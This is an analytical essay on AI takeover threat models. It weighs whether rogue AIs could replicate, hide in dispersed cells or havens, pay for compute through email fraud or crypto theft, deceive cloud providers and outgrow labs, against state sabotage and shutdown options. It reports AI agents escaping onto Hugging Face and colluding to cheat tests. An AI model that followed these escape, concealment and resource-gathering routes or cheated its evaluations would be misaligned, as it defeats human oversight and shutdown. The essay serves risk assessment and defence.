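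Several misaligned AIs might also cooperate. Finnveden thought they would probably overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. Another commenter, GideonF, suggested that one of them might do better by helping humans defeat the rest in exchange for, say, 80 percent of all future resources. Davidson added that a single defector could expose the others, and that humans can back their promises with legal institutions. Thane Ruthenis replied that humans could not verify or enforce a bargain with a superintelligence. Finnveden favored offering deals but thought there was a less than 50 percent chance that humans would credibly offer a large share of future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover.

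Kokotajlo raised a further problem for the survivor argument. He wrote that Buterin's measures might prevent a sudden, total defeat, but that a power grid able to withstand superintelligent hacking would not be enough to keep France safe. France would also have to beat a military of robots and drones built with the combined industry of the United States and China. A country in that position would have survived the first attack but would be unable to reverse the takeover. Finnveden suggested that a government might reduce this danger by giving different military units AIs from different companies, although those AIs could all turn out to be misaligned.

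### Sabotage by rival states

States might be able to act before an AI attacks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that major powers can already stop one another from building a dominant AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state that sees a rival racing toward superintelligence has reason to intervene whether or not the rival can control what it builds, because either outcome threatens the first state's survival.

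The proposed interventions escalate. A state starts by spying on its rival to learn what to target. It might then use insiders or hackers to secretly tamper with the rival's AI training, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian nuclear facilities. If that fails, it can launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then bomb the data centers. As a last resort, it can threaten other things the rival values.

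For this threat to work, states have to find the rival's project in time and recognize it as dangerous, and the rival's leaders have to be rational enough for the threat to deter them. Attack also has to remain easier than protection. Hendrycks and colleagues think it is easier, because above-ground data centers cannot currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Building them deep underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

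The same argument casts doubt on the idea that the best labs are well defended. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that AI companies could secure their information against a superpower. They think one previously unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service, would be enough to spy on most of them. If states can restrain AI projects because even the leading companies are easy to hack, an AI with comparable skills could hack them too.

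### An AI spread over many countries

Sabotage works best against a large project at a known location, run by people who fear losing it. An AI that had copied itself around the world would have no single location, and destroying one copy might accomplish little. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this in a separate passage on deliberately released AI agents, which they say could spread to scattered data centers and steal money to fund larger plans. They warn that "there may be no wrestling back control." Their argument for sabotage therefore applies mainly to stopping a dangerous AI before it gets out.

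*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the think tank RAND, examines what the United States could do on its own after an AI had spread. It leaves out missile strikes on power stations and data centers because they seemed too hard to carry out worldwide. All the options it considers have serious problems.

| Option | What it would take | Main problems |
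|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons detonated in space | About 150 detonations to cover a tenth of the world's land strongly | Buildings shield electronics; other nuclear powers might retaliate |
| Withdrawing the main internet routes | Control of nearly all major backbone providers, many of them abroad | The AI might find other routes |
| Shutting down the system that translates website names into numerical addresses | Control of 12 organizations, nine of them based in the United States | The AI could use the numerical addresses directly |
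| Disconnecting exchange points and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Satellites and private links would remain |
| Releasing other AIs to hunt it or compete for its computers | Tools that are still speculative | Humans might lose control of them too |

Cutting internet connections would at most contain the AI, and people would then have to eradicate it without using the internet. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, so preventing that situation matters most. If authorities can identify specific targets, cutting power to a group of data centers or a region would probably be better than any global measure.

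Spreading out also has a drawback for the AI. A few copies hidden on ordinary computers are hard to find, but they have little computing power and control very little. To run millions of copies or direct an army of robots, the AI would need large facilities and a lot of electricity. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centers, and a state that found one could attack it. The AI might deter an attack by renting space in facilities with many legitimate customers, who would also be harmed.

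Survival alone is therefore not a victory for either the AI or humans. If an AI is hiding on a few machines and a government cannot find it, neither has won, and the result depends on which of them gains strength faster.

### Surviving and acting in time

A strong state may survive an attack but fail to notice it and respond before it becomes irreversible. Suppose the state has a 95 percent chance of surviving an attempted takeover and, if it survives, a 20 percent chance of acting in time. Its chance of stopping the takeover is then 19 percent. Guaranteeing its survival would raise this only to 20 percent, but doubling its chance of acting in time would raise it to 38 percent.

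Even well-resourced developers can be slow to notice when their models escape. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of US Representative Ted Lieu, recounts how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They operated unchecked on the internet for four days and used exposed logins to get into at least four other services, although OpenAI was among the companies best placed to understand them. The incident was nowhere near a takeover, but four days could be a long time for a more capable AI that was trying to copy itself.

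Governments might then disagree about whom to fight. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants played senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack. The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. According to RAND's full report, they didn't learn until about a week later in game time that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. By then, the agents had spread so widely that many players thought an effective response might be almost impossible.

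Another exercise, based on *AI 2027*, had a similar result even though the warning was unmistakable. According to a participant's account in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, governments cooperated and unplugged AI servers internationally, but this took a few months. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The humans had also switched off every other AI that might have been able to compete with it.

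Both exercises are weak evidence about who would win, because RAND's organizers decided how far the agents had spread, and the players in the other game judged at the end that the hidden AI would probably find a way to expand. They are better evidence about human behavior. Experienced people struggled to choose a response and, in one case, disabled some of their own best defenses. Companies have begun to build emergency shutdown systems, but *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers do not know whether humans could stop a system designed to evade them.

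People could make up for slow responses by preparing in advance, but they may not do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, asked on LessWrong why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions encouraged by other AIs, if defensive technology really keeps pace with threats. He wrote this comment before reading Buterin's essay. In *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, Otto doubts that leaders will pay for better protection while many of them do not believe in the danger. This doubt is reasonable, but a visible failed attack could change their minds, and the argument from survivors allows for that kind of second chance.

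A gradual takeover might never set off such an alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues describe companies and armed forces that hand over one decision after another to AIs because refusing would leave them behind their competitors. People lose the skills to run things themselves, and switching the AIs off becomes more and more disruptive. The strongest state could then still have all its weapons and data centers, yet be unable to use the weapons without the AIs it would have to fight against.

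## The argument that each step of a takeover faces a different defender

A third view is that success depends on weak defenders at some steps of a takeover and on strong defenders at others. People who hold this view can accept that an AI would find many badly guarded machines and still doubt that the machines would help it much against a major military.

### The 2024 exchange on autonomous replication

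*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024), a LessWrong discussion, states this view most clearly. It concerns autonomous replication, an AI's ability to copy itself onto new computers and keep running without human help. Segerie argued that this ability could mark a point of no return. Such an AI would open an account with a cloud provider, pay for a machine, install itself there and repeat the process. Restarting every machine at the large providers would not get rid of it, because a copy could lie dormant on a home computer, or someone who had downloaded the model could launch it again. Segerie expected the copies best at avoiding shutdown to become the most common. He put the chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60 percent once AIs could adapt well enough to hide and resist shutdown.

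The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that this way of life would suit a superintelligence but would badly handicap anything less capable. The AIs would have to evade people who wanted to shut them down while using far less computing power than the leading labs to improve just as fast. The more copies they ran, the easier they would be to detect. Ngo worried more about the millions of AIs that people would deploy on purpose, some to build better AIs. He compared rogue copies to North Korea's weapons program in a world where the United States and China were racing to invent something far more destructive than nuclear weapons.

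Hjalmar Wijk took a position between the two in comments collected on a related forum as *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*. He is a researcher at METR, which tests what AI models can do. Wijk argued that AIs with roughly human abilities might be hard to shut down completely, even if the world made a concerted effort. They could pay people to buy GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, from ordinary shops, or to set up fake start-ups that order them. If some countries tightened their rules, others might keep theirs loose to attract AI talent. The AIs could also split into dozens or hundreds of cells with separate security, so finding one would not expose the rest. Governments have struggled to eliminate insurgencies and hacker networks even with great effort.

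Wijk still thought the world could shut rogue AIs out of most of the GPU supply, and that their position would worsen as people handled newer chips with more care. He did not argue that they could get 5 percent of the world's GPUs, or enough to rival a well-resourced legitimate organization. He also did not argue that the skills needed to survive would be enough for a takeover. A takeover would probably require further abilities, many more resources, or AIs that armed forces had already deployed aggressively in key areas.

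Ryan Greenblatt, another participant, pointed out that an AI that couldn't survive on its own could still do serious damage from inside the company that built it, if the company gave it wide access and few controls. Wijk agreed that he had put his point too broadly. An AI in that position could skip the steps where weak defenders matter and would face a strong defender from the start.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

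Karnofsky's argument that AIs with human-level skills could defeat humanity relies on their numbers. He estimates that there could be several hundred million copies, assuming that training the first such system takes about 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ per second. The computing used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year. They would outnumber the active and reserve members of the US armed forces by more than 100 to 1, and their population might reach billions with more hardware and more efficient software.

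Having many copies would help the AIs little if people could switch them off. Most copies would run in a few concentrated places, which humans could attack or unplug once they recognized the threat, so Karnofsky's AIs need a base that is safe from interference. A fairly modest property might house a huge number of them. They would need only one such site, and it could be anywhere the authorities do not look closely, or in a country whose government has made a deal with the AIs.

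Lax local rules are not enough for the rest of the plan. They would give the AIs time to build weapons or hack military equipment, but would not weaken any foreign army. Karnofsky answers that AIs elsewhere could join in. Humans who switched off these disloyal AIs would then get little use from their own servers and robots, while the AIs at the base kept growing.

This assumes that AIs would cooperate with one another. When a reader objected that even slightly different goals might divide them, Karnofsky replied that there was no clear answer. There is now some evidence that separate agents can organize themselves. Wijk reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate test environments used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat. But they had similar tasks and the same developer, so their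 behavior is weak evidence about whether AIs from rival companies would cooperate against humans.

Karnofsky also considers a world where people deliberately run very few human-level AIs. Most of the world's computing power would then be available to the first AI that escaped. The researcher Carl Shulman compares this situation to dry tinder waiting for a spark. The AI could break into a few servers, recruit human allies and have them rent more. Weak targets would matter more than in a world full of AIs, because the escaped AI would have little competition for hardware.

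### A test for sorting steps

Each step of a takeover can be sorted by asking what the AI has to succeed against:

- any one target out of many;
- enough targets to reach a total;
- every member of a particular set.

Suppose defender i has protection level dᵢ and holds an amount rᵢ of some resource, and an attack of strength s beats every defender whose protection level is below s. If an AI needs to beat only one defender, and any will do, it succeeds when s is greater than the lowest dᵢ. If it needs a total amount R of the resource, the defenders it can beat must together hold at least R. If it has to beat every defender in a particular set, s must be greater than the highest dᵢ in that set.

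For example, imagine five defenders who between them own all the world's computing power.

| Protection level | Share of computing power | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 4% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 20% |
| 7 | 30% | 50% |
| 9 | 50% | 100% |

An AI that needs 5 percent of the resource has to be able to beat a defender at level 2. For 20 percent it has to beat level 4, and for anything above 50 percent it has to beat level 9, the same level as if it had to disable the strongest defender. The figures are invented, but wherever well-protected organizations own most of a resource, an AI that needs more of it has to beat stronger defenders.

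In an acquisition step, the AI gathers resources and can take them from any targets that hold them. It may need to succeed against only one target, or to collect a certain total from any number of them. A decisive step fails unless the AI beats, disables or wins over every defender in a particular set, which may have only one member.

RepliBench, a series of tests by Black, Stickland and colleagues, also divides autonomous replication into parts: obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights, installing the model on new hardware and staying there. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run it. RepliBench divides the parts by skill, but they also involve different defenders. To copy out a private model's weights, an AI would have to get past the model's developer, but it could do the other three wherever security was worst.

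The next table applies the test to eight parts of a takeover.

| Step | What the AI needs | Reason | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footholds | Any one target | Any badly maintained machine will do, unless the AI needs to enter a particular network | No |
| Money | A total | Money from different sources adds up | Only the amount |
| Computing power | A total | Hardware from different owners adds up, but a large total requires the biggest owners | Yes |
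| Stolen model weights | Any one holder of the model | One copy is enough, but few organizations hold the best models | Yes |
| Surviving shutdown | Any one haven | A single surviving copy can spread again | Yes |
| Chip supply | Every essential stage of production | A few companies make most advanced chips and the machines that produce them | Yes |
| Weapons | Depends on the weapon | One laboratory might supply a pathogen, while a robot army needs many factories | Yes |
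| Ending resistance | Every defender who could reverse the takeover | The takeover is incomplete while one of them can still act | Yes |

An AI might get even its first foothold inside a well-resourced company, close to the weights and computing power it would use, rather than among the weakest defenders. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a 2026 study of rogue deployments, meaning AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that models could start "minimal" rogue deployments at all four companies it studied (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic). Such a deployment might not last long once staff started looking for it.

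The disagreement over computing power is mostly about what the AI wants it for. A few copies in hiding would need little, but Ngo was thinking of AIs that would have to keep up with the leading labs. Another commenter suggested that AIs good at hacking could end up with more hardware than the labs, because they would be willing to steal it.

Gaining control of the chip supply is a decisive step only if the AI needs new chips. An AI that could finish its takeover with existing hardware could ignore the factories, at least until that hardware wore out. An AI planning to do without humans would eventually need the whole production chain, but it could take control of the chain after the takeover.

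Weapons are hard to classify because an AI could acquire them in such different ways. To use an existing nuclear arsenal, it has to get past the particular military that controls it. To build a robot army, it needs many factories and a lot of material, which it could gather from many places if nobody interfered. To get a contagious pathogen, it might need only one careless laboratory. A pathogen could also eliminate much of the resistance to a takeover, which is one reason the last row is disputed too. The other reason is disagreement over which defenders could reverse a takeover.

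### How long one haven is enough

A single haven is enough only while other governments leave it alone. If a powerful state is willing to act abroad, the AI has to hide from that state, deter it or defeat it, and the quality of the local police no longer matters much.

Governments might not be willing to remove autonomous AIs. One participant in the 2024 exchange knew of no law anywhere against an autonomous AI that obeyed all other laws. Removing such AIs worldwide would require the agreement of dozens of countries, or attacks on computers in the ones that refused. The US and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear program show that states sometimes do this, but an AI that seemed to leave people alone might not look dangerous enough to justify an attack. The participant put the chance of a very cautious response, including hunting down every autonomous AI, at about 60 percent.

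The kind of haven also matters. Wijk's cells survive by being small, numerous and unlike one another. If there were 100 of them and authorities independently had a 95 percent chance of finding each one, the probability that at least one survived would be about 99 percent. If a shared weakness meant that authorities would find either all of them or none, that probability would fall to 5 percent. Karnofsky's base, with its factories, would be much harder to hide. Weak defenders can therefore shelter an AI while it stays small, but it has to deal with strong ones as it grows.

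Recent experiments make the small havens more plausible than they were in 2024. Palisade Research found that AI models could copy themselves onto other machines without human help, as Landymore reports in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself between computers, that is run by AI agents. People could stop older worms such as WannaCry by repairing the specific flaws they used, but a worm run by AI agents can look for whatever weakness each machine has. The agents use a freely available model, which they install on the new machine if the hardware allows. Otherwise they rely on the copy they came from.

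These results support the claim that rogue AIs could be hard to eradicate, but they don't show that such AIs could take over. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) rate loss-of-control events separately on severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). A worm that nobody could eliminate but that did little damage would rate high on persistence and low on severity, while a takeover would rate high on both.

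### Stolen, published and rented models

Model weights don't fit the test neatly. An AI needs only one copy, which suggests that the weakest holder's security determines whether it can get one. But when a company keeps its best model private, only that company and perhaps a few partners hold the weights, and even the weakest of them may be fairly strong. The weights could be easier to get if the AI can reach them through a less careful supplier.

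Publishing a model's weights removes this barrier, because anyone can then download them and no defender can take back every copy. The worm that Guan and colleagues describe shows how published weights could end up on badly defended machines without anyone breaking into an AI company. Published models usually lag behind the best private ones, so an AI that used them would give up some ability in exchange for independence.

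An AI agent could also keep using a frontier model that stayed on its developer's servers. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 essay, considers agents such as those built with OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model act on a user's behalf. The essay notes that a small set of text files defines each agent, while a language model does its thinking. It would be quite difficult for current frontier models to copy out their own weights and run elsewhere, but an agent of this kind only has to copy its text files. However, it depends on outside services. A model provider that noticed the agent could close its account, so the agent would have to keep deceiving the provider or find another one.

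Which of these would be enough depends on the steps that follow. A published model might be enough to hide on neglected machines, where even a simple attack can work. It would be much harder to use a published model to beat defenders who find and fix their own flaws with the best private models. The AI would then need frontier weights or continued access to a frontier model, and either way it would have to get past or deceive a strong company.

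### How gains from weak targets could help against strong ones

The main objection to sorting steps in this way is that they affect one another. An AI could use money and computing power taken from careless owners to develop better hacking tools, pay bribes or acquire weapons, which would make the strong defenders easier to beat. Poor security at the weak targets would then affect every later step, including those that require beating the best defender.

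For example, suppose an AI with a strength of 3 faces the five imaginary defenders, and each percentage point of all computing power it captures adds 0.25 to its strength. It can beat the two weakest defenders and take 5 percent. That raises its strength to 4.25, which is enough to beat the defender at level 4. It then holds 20 percent and has a strength of 8, so it can beat the defender at level 7. With half of all computing power, its strength is 15.5, and it can beat the strongest defender too.

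If each percentage point added only 0.15, the AI would reach a strength of 3.75 after its first gains and get no further. In this example, the AI beats every defender if each point adds more than 0.2, but gets no further than the two weakest if each point adds less. Defenders can also respond to the early attacks. If every remaining defender improved by one level, the AI that gained 0.25 per point would also stop at 5 percent, because it would have a strength of 4.25 and face a defender at level 5.

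The objection would succeed in the real world only if weak targets held enough of what the AI lacked and strong defenders had weaknesses that more resources could exploit. Extra computing power can let the AI search longer for software flaws, for instance, but it helps less against a weapon with no network connection, unless the AI can also bribe or deceive the weapon's operators. The AI would also have to gain strength faster than its opponents and avoid being stopped while it was still small.

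Ngo and Greenblatt disagreed mainly about the requirement that rogue AIs gain strength faster than the labs. Suppose rogue AIs have 1 percent of a leading lab's computing power. If both double their computing power every year, the rogue AIs never catch up. If the rogue AIs double theirs every six months and the lab still takes a year, they catch up in about 6.6 years. If the lab stops expanding while they keep that pace, they catch up in about 3.3 years. Greenblatt therefore worried that people might want to slow AI development because it had become dangerous, and that rogue AIs would then overtake the labs. Ngo answered that a world able to coordinate such a slowdown could also severely restrict rogue AIs. Greenblatt accepted that this would reduce the danger, but thought cutting them off completely might be considerably harder than slowing the labs. He suggested that quite powerful rogue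 AIs might make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20 percent less likely to work.

Another commenter asked why rogue AIs would have to match the labs' research if they could steal the results. Stealing them could save the AIs years, but they would have to break into the labs, which are some of the strongest defenders, before catching up with them. Resources taken from weak targets might help them try, but their success would still depend on how well the labs guarded their work.

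## How much money and computing power weak targets could supply

Poorly guarded money and hardware can help a rogue AI against a leading lab only if there is enough of both. Published estimates of who owns AI chips and how much criminals steal allow a rough calculation of how many copies of itself such an AI could run.

### Who owns the world's AI chips

Analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 data-center chips that would match it. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. New chips take weeks or months to install, so probably only 12 to 16 million were running.

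Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the total, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The remaining 29 percent is about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies held roughly 1.16 million of these, according to an estimate relayed by *Weekly*, a chip industry newsletter. The developer xAI, now part of SpaceX, had around 0.6 million. That leaves about 4 million with smaller cloud companies and everyone else.

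Not all of these 4 million chips are easy to steal or rent anonymously. CoreWeave, a cloud company outside the five giants, supplies OpenAI and has good reason to protect its machines. But the giants rent out many of their own chips, and an AI with a careless customer's password could run on a well-guarded provider's hardware. If one in ten of the 4 million chips were badly guarded, which is a guess, weak owners would hold 400,000.

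These totals leave out some hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, for example, doesn't count chips smuggled into China. In the 2024 exchange on autonomous replication, Wijk also pointed to the many untracked gaming processors that can run smaller models.

### What criminals take in a year

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a supplier or an executive and gets an employee to send a payment to the wrong account. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $3 billion in losses from this fraud in 2025, out of $20.877 billion from all internet crime. CyberScoop notes that many victims never report these crimes, so the true figures are higher.

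METR argued in a November 2024 post that rogue AIs would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took 5 percent of the money from this fraud. Five percent of the FBI's figure for 2025 would be less, at $150 million. METR also saw no decisive barrier to rogue AIs reaching a large scale.

Cryptocurrency theft brings in similar sums, and North Korea takes most of it. A United Nations panel found that North Korean hackers stole more than $1.7 billion in 2022, according to Asia Business Daily's *UN Security Council North Korea Sanctions Committee*. The US State Department put their 2025 total at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). Total worldwide cryptocurrency theft that year was about $3.4 billion, according to an estimate in Asia News Network's *North Korea leads global crypto hacks with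 $2 billion in 2025* (2025).

The total for 2026 is already much higher. North Korea had stolen $7.4 billion by October 30, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, and about $6.36 billion of that came from a single theft from the exchange Binance on October 29.

Little of the stolen cryptocurrency came from weak targets. Fortune (2025) reported that three hacks accounted for more than two thirds of the cryptocurrency stolen in 2025, and TRM Labs attributes $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion North Korea has stolen since 2017 to five hacks. An AI that could rob only careless companies and individuals would have to rely on something more like email fraud, which collects many small payments from many victims.

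Big thefts also attract attention at once. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) puts the first transfers at about 4:20 p.m. and the first freezes at 5:14 p.m. In between, the thieves hurried to swap $325 million of coins that their issuers could freeze for $285 million of a currency that nobody can freeze, losing 12 percent. Issuers and others froze nearly $2.7 billion in all, but according to TRM Labs, the thieves still held $2.4 billion that no issuer could freeze. VOA reports that North Korea has turned all of the $1.4 billion it stole from another exchange, Bybit, into ordinary money.

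### A fleet of 100,000 chips

The following calculation uses illustrative inputs. Suppose a rogue AI's weights take up 10 terabytes, so that each cluster running it needs 20 servers with eight H100 chips apiece. A participant in the 2024 exchange estimated that such a cluster, connected by an ordinary data-center network, could produce up to about 15,000 tokens a second. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. If each copy of the AI works at 50 tokens a second, then:

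- one cluster of 160 chips runs 15,000 / 50 = 300 copies;
- 100,000 chips make up 625 clusters, which run 187,500 copies;
- at $2 per chip-hour, the fleet costs 100,000 × $2 × 8,760 hours, or about $1.75 billion a year.

Each copy would cost about $9,300 a year. Since copies can run 24 hours a day, 187,500 of them would work as many hours as 820,000 full-time workers. How much they would get done depends on the model's ability, which the calculation leaves out.

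The same prices show what various criminal incomes would buy.

| Yearly income | Amount | Chips | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of email payment fraud reported to the FBI | $150 million | 8,600 | 16,000 |
| All of that fraud | $3 billion | 171,000 | 321,000 |
| All cryptocurrency theft worldwide in 2025 | $3.4 billion | 194,000 | 364,000 |
| All internet crime losses reported to the FBI | $20.9 billion | 1.19 million | 2.2 million |

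An AI paying for 100,000 chips through email fraud alone would need to steal the equivalent of more than half of all the email fraud losses the FBI recorded, and keep all of it. The $2.4 billion left over from the Binance theft would pay for the chips for about 16 months.

A rogue AI might not need to steal. A copy costs about $1.07 an hour to run, so several hundred thousand copies doing honest remote work under false names could pay for themselves if they earned more than that. But AI companies sell the same kind of labor. If competition drove its price down to the cost of the computing, a rogue AI would have no profit to fund growth, and its costs would be higher still if it had to pay helpers and keep its identity secret.

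A leading lab has far more chips than the rogue fleet would. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.19 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), though the true number for OpenAI could be from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The rogue fleet would be 6 percent the size of OpenAI's. By the same calculation, OpenAI could have run about 3.3 million copies of the 10-terabyte model, and all the world's AI chips at the time could have run about 30 million. The world would therefore need many more chips to run Karnofsky's several hundred million copies of a model this size.

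These results depend heavily on model size. The next table assumes that the number of chips in a cluster scales with model size, while each cluster still produces 15,000 tokens a second.

| Size of the weights | Chips per cluster | Copies on 100,000 chips | Yearly cost per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 terabytes | 800 | 37,500 | $46,700 |
| 10 terabytes | 160 | 187,500 | $9,300 |
| 5 terabytes | 80 | 375,000 | $4,700 |
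| 1 terabyte | 16 | 1,875,000 | $930 |

The 5-terabyte row could represent the 10-terabyte model after compression, which usually reduces quality a little. If it represents a different, smaller model, that model would usually be less capable. A rogue AI would have to choose between running many weak copies and a few strong ones, depending on the task. Many weak copies would be better for sending fraudulent emails to a million companies. Finding an unknown flaw in a well-maintained system takes skill, and a thousand mediocre copies may never find a flaw that one excellent copy would.

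### Estimates of rogue populations

The most detailed forecast of a rogue population is the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario that branches from *AI 2027* in mid-2026. In it, someone publishes the weights of a model capable enough to survive on its own. People launch copies, some through carelessness and many on purpose, often with some starting cryptocurrency. About 100,000 copies are running by November 2026 and about a million by early 2027.

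The scenario sorts the first 100,000 by what they are trying to do:

- 70 percent earn money, mostly for the people or companies that launched them;
- 20 percent carry out cyberwarfare, with states providing the initial resources;
- 7 percent have assorted goals, such as spreading a message or helping as many people as possible;
- 3 percent want to do damage.

Most of these AIs are therefore rogue only in the sense that nobody can control them anymore. About 3,000 are destructive, and at the prices used above, they would occupy ten clusters and cost $28 million a year. These destructive AIs are no better at hacking than human professionals, and most of their attacks fail.

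The growth depends on several assumptions. Governments could stop the AIs by shutting down most data centers, but decide this would cost too much. They go after the most harmful copies and leave many others alone. In early 2027 a much stronger model called Agent-2 leaks, and within about a month it has replaced most of the earlier population. New laws require cloud companies to check customers' identities thoroughly, but Agent-2 gets around most checks by hacking, or by paying or deceiving people.

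The size of Agent-2 is the main limit on the population's further growth. The scenario's author says in a comment that the model is too large for there ever to be more than a few million copies, and the calculation above gives a similar limit. Three million copies of a 10-terabyte model would need 1.6 million chips, almost as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and would cost $28 billion a year. That cost is more than all the losses reported to the FBI, so a population of that size would also need legal earnings, government money or stolen computing power.

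*It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, an earlier short story by Gwern Branwen, has a far higher ceiling. An AI called Clippy uses one flaw in the Linux operating system to take over a billion devices. This works because each device in the story has enough computing power to be useful. If each had 8 gigabytes of free memory, a 10-terabyte model would have to be split among 1,250 of them, and would then run very slowly over home internet connections. But a billion devices would be an enormous resource for an AI small enough to fit on one.

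November 2026 has passed, and the public incidents look quite different from the forecast. For instance, the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that shared a message board were taking part in OpenAI's own tests and did not have to find or pay for their hardware.

### How well AI models can replicate

RepliBench, which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, is now mostly of historical interest. The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. The models could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of simple security setups, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own.

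The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models' success rate on the institute's simplified tests of self-replication rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. At that point, the institute had no evidence of any model trying to replicate spontaneously.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) tested whether models could break into vulnerable servers, copy themselves onto them and continue from there. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6 percent of attempts, and Opus 4.6, released less than a year later, succeeded in 81 percent. The success rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0 percent with GPT-5 to 33 percent with GPT-5.4. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

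In the same experiments, a much smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, spread across four machines on three continents after a single instruction. Its weights are public, and its 27 billion parameters fit on one H100. An AI like this could run on almost any neglected AI server instead of needing 160 chips in one place, but it is much less capable than the large models in the calculation. The UK institute estimates that the best public models, which are considerably bigger than Qwen3.6-27B, trail the best private ones by four to eight months.

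These experiments are weak evidence of how large a rogue population could become. The servers had known weaknesses, and no owner was trying to remove the intruder. An AI that wanted to maintain 100,000 chips would have to keep paying for them while people looked for it.

### What would limit growth

A larger fleet of chips is easier to notice. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, and a data center uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, so 100,000 H100s would need about 140 megawatts, as much as 110,000 American homes. A single site that used that much power would be conspicuous. If the AI split the chips among 625 sites, each would use about as much power as 180 homes and would not stand out much. But the AI would then need hundreds of landlords or cloud accounts, and would have to move $4.8 million a day without alerting banks.

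A fleet of clusters that gets harder to hide as it grows can only get so large, even if the last few copies are nearly impossible to remove. Suppose, using invented rates, that the AI earns enough to add 15 percent more clusters each month, and that the share the authorities find each month rises by one percentage point for every 40 clusters in operation. With 40 clusters, the AI gains 15 percent a month and loses 1 percent. At 600, it loses clusters as fast as it adds them, and growth stops. If stricter checks on customers cut its expansion to 7.5 percent a month, growth would stop at 300.

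People disagree about how strictly sellers check their customers. Ngo thought in 2024 that it would be hard to stop rogue AIs from committing crimes but relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing power. Another participant disagreed, because governments would have to control every purchase or rental of an ordinary eight-chip server. A third said they had rented three of these servers the week before without any identity check.

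Sellers also have a financial reason to ignore suspicious customers, and checks on customers only work if the seller is willing to lose the sale. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a cloud provider notices several accounts that pay in cryptocurrency and run unusually large workloads, and realizes that the customer is probably a very capable AI. Reporting it would likely mean losing the equipment without compensation, so someone at the company instead copies the AI's weights and sells access to them on the dark web.

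Large amounts of computing power have become harder for everyone to get. Epoch AI reports that the price of a chip-hour rose by about 30 percent in 2026, which would bring the yearly cost of the illustrative fleet to $2.3 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for part of one xAI data center and all of another, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A rogue AI that wanted a large block of chips would be bidding against companies that can spend this much. It would do better to rent small lots or hijack other people's machines, though owners will often notice when their expensive chips are busy with somebody else's work.

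Legitimate fleets keep growing. The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, and OpenAI's computing power has been quadrupling every year. Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about fourfold again in 2026. If OpenAI kept up that pace, a rogue fleet that stayed at 100,000 chips would fall from 6 percent of OpenAI's computing power to 1.4 percent in one year and less than 0.4 percent in two. To stay at 6 percent for two years, it would have to grow to 1.6 million chips. At $2 per chip per hour, those would cost $28 billion a year, or about $17 billion if chips continued to become 30 percent more cost-effective annually.

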